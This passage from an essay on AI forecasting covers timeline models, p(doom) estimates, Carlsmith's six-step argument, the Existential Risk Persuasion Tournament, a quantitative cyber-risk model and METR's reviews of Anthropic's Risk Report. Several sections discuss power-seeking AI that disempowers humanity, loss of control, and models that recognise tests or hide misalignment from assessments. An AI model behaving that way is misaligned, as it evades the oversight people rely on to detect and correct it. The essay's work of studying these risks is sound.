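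The figure would be misleading if used to measure what the delay achieved. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes Amodei's explanation that the time was meant primarily for improving security and alignment (making an AI's aims match what its developers intend). A model of when capabilities arrive cannot estimate how much six weeks of that work would improve safety. Lifland offers the comparison only "from a capabilities delay perspective".

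Lifland's policy argument would hold even if the model's estimate had a large error. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. Even if the delay postponed dangerous capabilities by the full six weeks, about fifteen times the model's estimate, it would fall far short of that. Kahn and Mann recommended this kind of a fortiori comparison.

The same model gives larger effects for a waiting period, in which a company waits a set time before using each new AI model in its own research. Lifland estimated that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay full automation of AI research by about two months and automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months, with "high uncertainty" about both. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, ran the group's takeoff model for a further milestone, superintelligence.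 They estimated a delay of 126 days for a 60-day wait and 37 days for a 14-day wait. Outsiders can therefore reuse the model, but their results depend on its assumptions and so do not confirm them.

### Testing models on real work

Extrapolations assume that progress on measurable tasks carries over to real work, including research. *Our latest work*, the research group Epoch AI's list of its reports, describes a more direct check from November 2026. Epoch gave six AI models real tasks from its own work, and none met its standard for an employee. The six included Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which had the two highest scores on Epoch's own index of AI capabilities.

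METR's November update also suggests that a time horizon measured on software tasks may not work as a forecast for all research. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and that its staff judged none of the evaluations useful. Developers can train models most easily on tasks where a computer can check the answer, and time horizons mostly come from tasks of that kind.

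Still, these results do not refute the timeline models. AI can speed up research by writing code and running experiments long before it can do a researcher's whole job, and METR's estimate for Anthropic suggests that it is already speeding up research there. Both tests measure ability at one moment, not the rate of improvement. The results count most against forecasts in which coding is the last serious obstacle.

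### How earlier forecasts have fared

In *Escape from Model-Land* (2019), Erica Thompson and Leonard Smith use "model-land" to mean the world inside a model, where the model's assumptions hold by definition. They say people can get out of it by repeatedly comparing the model's forecasts with events that were not used to build it, or by using expert judgment about how far to trust the model. AI forecasters can make such comparisons every few months, whereas Kahn and Mann's planners had little chance to make them because the wars they planned for never came.

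Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that progress on the scenario's quantitative measures had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. By August 2026 the group's estimate was 70% to 90%. That is respectable for so specific a scenario, but progress varied widely between measures. Second Thoughts, a newsletter, pointed out that AI's speed-up of research was at only 17% of the prediction, and that the 65% mostly reflected measures such as benchmark scores and data-centre construction. The speed-up drives the rest of the scenario, so this looked like a serious miss. But in November Lifland and colleagues concluded from METR's report that the speed-up was five months ahead of the scenario.

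Other forecasts have missed in both directions. Greenblatt had seen fairly compelling reasons to expect very fast progress in 2025, perhaps an eight-hour horizon by August, but this did not happen. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* describes a forecast for the end of 2026 with a median horizon of about 24 hours, a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40 hours. When Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours early in the year, the forecast looked much too slow. By November the longest horizon was 27 hours, close to the median, although METR had changed its tasks in the meantime.

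Older models gave much later dates. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* revisits a 2020 model that gave a median of 2053 for artificial general intelligence, and a 2023 revision that moved the median to 2043, which now also feels late to its author. Nobody can score these forecasts yet, or those for the automated coder and the superhuman researcher, so the track record covers only the early part of the curves, where the rival shapes differ least.

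## Estimates of the probability of AI catastrophe

An estimate that AI has a 5% chance of destroying humanity is much harder to check than a forecast that AI will automate coding by a given year. The coding forecast eventually proves right or wrong, but humanity's survival is consistent with a 5% chance of extinction, and nobody would be left to check the estimate if humanity were destroyed. Such estimates are still common. People who work on AI call them "p(doom)", and some want governments to act on them. People disagree about whether a probability is a useful way to express ignorance about an unprecedented event.

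### The case against the numbers

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2024) accept forecasting existential risk (roughly, the risk of human extinction or a comparable permanent loss) as an academic exercise but object to basing public policy on the results. They argue that a government that restricts people's freedom owes them a justification, which requires explaining the basis for the estimate. They think a forecaster can appeal to past cases, a theory or personal judgment, and that none of these works for AI.

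Insurers estimate a driver's risk from past accidents among similar drivers, the "reference class". Choosing the class takes judgment, but for car accidents different choices might change the answer by only 20% or so. For extinction by AI, people have proposed as reference classes the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that we can't learn from any of these whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

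A good enough theory can replace past cases as the basis for estimating a probability. Sherlock Holmes once put the odds of catching a suspect at exactly two-thirds, because he had deduced that the man was searching six plaster busts for a hidden jewel. Astronomers can estimate the risk from giant asteroids by combining physics with records of thousands of small impacts. The nearest equivalents for AI are calculations of how much computing power would match a human brain, but their assumptions are much less certain and they do not cover loss of control.

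The remaining basis for an estimate is personal judgment. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a good track record may not make a forecaster's judgment reliable here, because skill at predicting elections need not carry over to an event so unlike them. They also argue that a track record cannot show whether a forecaster exaggerates rare risks. In their example, two forecasters know the true probability of every event, but one never gives an estimate below 1%. They calculate that it would take about a hundred million forecasts to show that the other is better under one common scoring rule, and about a trillion under another.

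This overstates the difficulty, because it mixes rare events with many ordinary ones. One could check only the forecasts of 1%. Suppose a forecaster gave 1% to each of 300 unrelated events whose true chance was one in a million. Almost certainly none would happen, whereas if the forecasts were right, the chance of none happening would be 0.99^300, or about 5%. A few hundred questions would therefore give decent evidence of exaggeration. But the objection that accuracy in one field may not carry over to another still stands, since a forecaster who is good at predicting rare bankruptcies may know nothing about AI.

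Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that the published estimates are too high, because people who believe AI can transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction may be more likely to take up forecasting. They acknowledge reasons why forecasters might also underestimate the risk, but set these aside because they think the burden of proof lies with those who want restrictions. That may be a fair rule for politics, but it doesn't help anyone estimate the risk.

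The statistician Philip Stark (2022), in *Pay No Attention to the Model Behind the Curtain*, calls the wider practice "quantifauxcation", which means assigning a meaningless number and then concluding that it must mean something because it is a number. His examples come from fields such as earthquake forecasting and climate policy, not AI. Stark accepts that a probability can describe a degree of belief, but points out that this changes the subject from physics to psychology. Such a probability may be good enough for deciding how much of one's own money to bet, but that is very different from setting policy for everyone.

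Stark also borrows a rule from a fellow statistician, Freedman, that nobody can pull a rabbit from a hat unless somebody has put one in. If a model produces a probability, its builder must have assumed something about chance at the start. With AI extinction, that assumption is somebody's judgment, and later arithmetic doesn't change that. The charge of quantifauxcation is fair when people treat the arithmetic as evidence in itself, but less fair when a forecaster labels the number as a guess and shows where it came from.

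### Deciding without a number

Governments have to decide whether to act on a risk even when they have no estimate of its probability. Suppose, with invented figures, that a policy costs $100 billion and would cut the chance of a loss valued at $100 trillion by a tenth. The policy is worth its cost if the chance of the loss is above 100 billion ÷ (0.1 × 100 trillion), or 1%. An official who rejects it as too expensive is acting as if the chance were lower than that. Kahn and Mann recommended this kind of break-even analysis, which here only requires people to judge whether the chance is above or below 1%.

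The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith says in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) that actions often express "bets" about the future even when nobody states a forecast. Stark would dispute the monetary value placed on the loss. Narayanan and Kapoor could say that the official is following a rule about who has to justify what, not betting.

They are more open to criticism for writing that restrictions on AI development are "likely to increase x-risk" while leaving the argument for a later essay. One reader commented that the uncertainty applies to this claim too. If nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to see how anyone can know that a policy would raise it.

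A second reader's comment raises a problem for both sides, because a policymaker needs to know how much a policy would change the risk, while a single p(doom) already includes guesses about what people will do to prevent a catastrophe. Astronomers can estimate asteroid risk by assuming that nobody will intervene, but AI risk has no such baseline because companies try to make their products controllable even without a policy requiring it. In the invented example, the assumption that the policy cuts the risk by a tenth would be at least as hard to defend as the 1% figure.

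Carlsmith's other reason for giving numbers is that they make disagreement more productive than phrases like "significant risk" do. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that numbers communicate well. They mention Lina Khan, who as chair of the US Federal Trade Commission called herself a techno-optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor would reserve that label for a figure about a thousand times smaller. But the story supports Carlsmith, because nobody would have noticed that they and Khan meant different things by optimism if she hadn't given a number.

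### Carlsmith's six steps

Carlsmith, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, divided one route to catastrophe by 2070 into six steps and estimated the probability of each, assuming that the earlier steps had happened.

| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| People can affordably build highly capable AI that makes plans and understands power | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to build it | 80% |
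| Building AI that would not seek power in unintended ways is much harder than building AI that would but still looks attractive to use | 40% |
| Some of the AI in use seeks power and causes over $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| This permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% |
| The result is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Carlsmith estimated the probability of AI catastrophe at about 5% by multiplying six probabilities (0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95), then raised the estimate to more than 10% in May 2022.

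Small changes to the probabilities compound when they are multiplied. Raising each of the first five by a tenth, so that 65% becomes 71.5%, would increase the product to about 8%, and lowering each by a tenth would reduce it to about 3%. Raising all five by a seventh would bring it to 10%. Carlsmith's low and high inputs gave results from about 1% to about 40%, and he admitted that his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending partly on his mood.

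Even that wide range covers only catastrophes in which all six steps happen. The full probability of an AI catastrophe also includes the chance of one that skips at least one step. For example, somebody might build dangerous AI out of scientific curiosity, without strong incentives, or AI that doesn't meet the description in the first step might seek power anyway. Carlsmith suggested adding a percentage point or two for such cases. He left out catastrophes that don't involve power-seeking AI, such as those in which AI empowers the wrong people.

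If the chance of catastrophe in the other 95% of futures were also 5%, it would add almost five percentage points, more than raising the five factors by a tenth does. Varying the six inputs could not reveal this, just as Kahn and Mann's compromise defence held up against every attack in the model until the enemy had a missile. But Carlsmith said he would be much less worried if one of the steps turned out to be false, so he presumably thought catastrophe by other routes was much less likely than 5%.

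The number of steps may also distort the estimate. People are reluctant to give any step a very high probability, so adding steps tends to lower the product. *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* raises the related concern that treating catastrophe as the thing that needs explaining biases readers towards low estimates. If humanity must instead succeed at several difficult tasks to be safe, multiplying the probabilities of success makes safety look unlikely. Carlsmith replied that using fewer steps can hide how many things have to go wrong. His three-step version also gave about 5%, but he had tried to keep the two versions consistent, so the match is only weak evidence that the number of steps doesn't affect the estimate.

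### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute tested whether argument could bring such estimates closer together. From June to October 2022, it ran a tournament with 169 forecasters. Of these, 89 were experts in subjects such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics, and 80 were superforecasters, people with excellent records in earlier forecasting contests. They first forecast alone. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes how they then discussed the questions in separate groups of experts and superforecasters, and later in mixed groups.

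The organisers offered prizes for good written reasons. They couldn't wait until 2100 to reward accuracy, so on long-range questions they rewarded people for predicting what the other forecasters would say. This gives people a reason to think about the evidence if they expect others to do the same, but it can also reward them for knowing their colleagues. Rose Hadshar, in an account written with the institute, notes that superforecasters outperformed experts at this mainly because they were better at predicting other superforecasters.

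The median superforecaster gave a 0.38% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median AI expert gave 3%. The organisers defined extinction as a population below 5,000. In the invented policy example, the two medians would fall on opposite sides of the 1% break-even point. Estimates also varied within each group, with the middle half of the experts ranging from 0.25% to 12%.

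Discussion did little to narrow the gap. Narayanan and Kapoor quote the institute's finding that "few minds were changed", even among the most active participants, and even though participants could earn money by persuading others. A follow-up study traced many of the disagreements to differences in worldview that went beyond AI. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that there was too little evidence to change anyone's mind, which is plausible, though people can also fail to respond to good evidence.

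The estimates did help to locate the disagreement, which was mostly about what happens once artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists, not about when it arrives. In a survey after the tournament, the organisers asked participants to assume that AGI, meaning roughly AI that can cheaply replace human labour, arrives by 2070. Among those who answered, the superforecasters' median probability of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts' from 2% to 6%. The experts' median was about nine times as high as the superforecasters' before the assumption and still six times as high after it. Only about 20 experts answered, and the wording of the question had changed slightly, so the exact ratios are unreliable.

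By mid-2025 the institute could score 38 of the short-term questions. Its report, *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, found that superforecasters and experts had done about equally well overall. *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, the institute's summary, added that participants, especially superforecasters, had underestimated AI progress. Language models scored much higher than expected on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading comprehension. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes the same pattern in an earlier experiment by Jacob Steinhardt, in which machine-learning researchers improved in the second year but superforecasters' forecasts were still too low.

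These misses are a reason to raise the superforecasters' 0.38% to the extent that it relied on slow progress, but they give little reason to adopt the experts' 3%, because the superforecasters' median was only 1% even when they assumed AGI would be developed. None of the 38 questions could test forecasts of what AI would do after surpassing people.

### A model of AI-assisted cyberattacks

Risk modellers have more evidence to use when the harm already happens every year. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), from the AI risk management organisation SaferAI, models nine kinds of cyberattack. It estimates the expected annual damage from each kind by multiplying four factors: the number of attackers, the number of attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from a successful attempt.

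In a hypothetical example, 50 groups each make 20 attempts a year, 5% of attempts succeed, and each success causes $1 million of damage, for a total of $50 million a year. If AI raised each of these four factors by 20%, the total would roughly double, because 1.2^4 is about 2.07.

The modellers first estimate the damage without AI, using threat reports, past cases and expert review. They divide an attack into steps taken from a standard catalogue of hackers' tactics and estimate the chance that each step succeeds. To estimate AI's effect, they ask experts how each factor would change if an AI model could solve hacking problems of a given difficulty from two existing tests. Nine cybersecurity experts did this for ransomware attacks on smaller companies. They gave estimates with confidence intervals, discussed their differences, and then estimated again. For the other scenarios, the modellers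 used language models in place of the experts.

The modellers then run a Monte Carlo calculation, repeatedly drawing values from each expert's ranges to get a distribution of possible damage. Unlike Kahn and Mann's class, which kept each plane's chances fixed, they vary the probabilities themselves, so the spread of their results reflects uncertainty about the inputs, but not about the four-factor formula or the choice of scenarios. The simulated experts were more confident than the human ones, especially about highly capable AI, so the spread is probably too narrow where language models supplied the estimates.

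In seven of the nine scenarios, the AI available at the time raised the estimated risk. Murray and colleagues recommend against using the exact numbers for decisions yet. They publish them so that experts can see exactly where they disagree, a reason Carlsmith also gives. The companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), adds that people can learn from wrong numbers. If a model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and no rise appears, they know to revise the model, but nobody can refute a prediction that damage will rise "significantly".

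The models include attackers' gains from AI but don't represent defenders' responses in detail. Murray and colleagues left out new defences because they expect attackers to adopt AI faster, and say the models could be extended. The models also leave out ways that attackers adapt. The ransomware group Cl0p, for instance, used to encrypt its victims' data as well as steal it, but now increasingly just steals it. Murray and colleagues expect to keep replacing their models for this reason, and say wholly new kinds of attack would need a different method. Ignoring better defences makes the estimates too high and ignoring new attacks makes them too low, and nobody knows which error is larger.

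The companion paper proposes using the method for other dangers, including loss of control of AI. That would be much harder, because the method mostly measures how far AI multiplies an existing risk, and multiplying a baseline of zero gives zero. Murray and colleagues mention this difficulty for attacks that don't yet happen. A modeller of loss of control would have to estimate the baseline by judgment, as Carlsmith did with his probabilities.

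### Alternatives to a single number

In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters about which events would change their estimates of the probability of extinction by AI, and turned the answers into 75 forecasting questions. Eight superforecasters then judged how likely each event was and how much it would change their estimates. The most informative question was about AI causing large-scale deaths followed by an ineffectual response. It scored about 6% of the maximum, compared with 0.3% for the best of the popular questions from forecasting websites. However, eight people is a tiny sample, and large-scale deaths would be a late warning.

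RAND has moved towards choosing plans that don't depend on the estimate. In *Lessons from RAND's Work on Planning Under Uncertainty for National Security* (2012), Paul Davis uses "deep uncertainty" for situations where people don't know which model to use, what the probabilities are or how to value the outcomes. Analysts then test a strategy under a wide range of conditions and map where it succeeds and fails. Two strategies may both work in the expected case while one of them fails almost everywhere else. Davis considers hedging against such failures more valuable than the last bit of optimisation for the expected case. This resembles Kahn and Mann's contingency design, except that analysts use computers to search far more than three attacks.

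Davis also rejects the usual practice of listing the assumptions, getting the policymaker to accept them and then presenting the results. The plan may fail badly if one of the assumptions is wrong, even if the policymaker found them reasonable.

Narayanan and Kapoor similarly want policies that suit a range of risk estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. The reader who said that uncertainty cuts both ways asked whether the policies should also work if the risk is high, and Davis's method would require checking that. Precautions that sacrifice little can meet both requirements, but a long halt to AI development can't, because it would sacrifice a lot if the risk is tiny and might be essential if the risk is large. For a choice like that, people still have to judge how likely each case is.

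Davis thinks good plans also identify signals that should trigger a change of course. AI companies try to do this with capability thresholds, but people can disagree about whether a model has crossed one. In its November 2026 *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. In May, METR had found that Anthropic's previous report did not adequately support its claim that this risk was "very low".

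Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) uses words rather than numbers to express how likely its main claims are. It gives four grounds for doubting that the models have severe, pervasive misalignment that the company has missed. According to the report, each ground makes this "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", and together they make it "very unlikely". That reasoning works if the grounds are largely independent, but not if one mistake could undermine several of them. Anthropic acknowledges one such possible mistake, which is that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. The report also claims that its "threat modeling is sufficient", which implies that it has left out no important route to catastrophe.

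In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this part of the case on METR's behalf in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they were not confident that the methods would detect a higher risk.

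That doubt greatly weakens a reassuring result. Suppose an assessment's result is "low" 95% of the time when the risk is low and 80% of the time when it is high. Someone who initially thought there was a 10% chance that the risk was high would still put that chance at almost 9% after a "low" result. Jurkovic and colleagues accepted the conclusion mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. Limited capabilities will become a weaker reason as the models improve.
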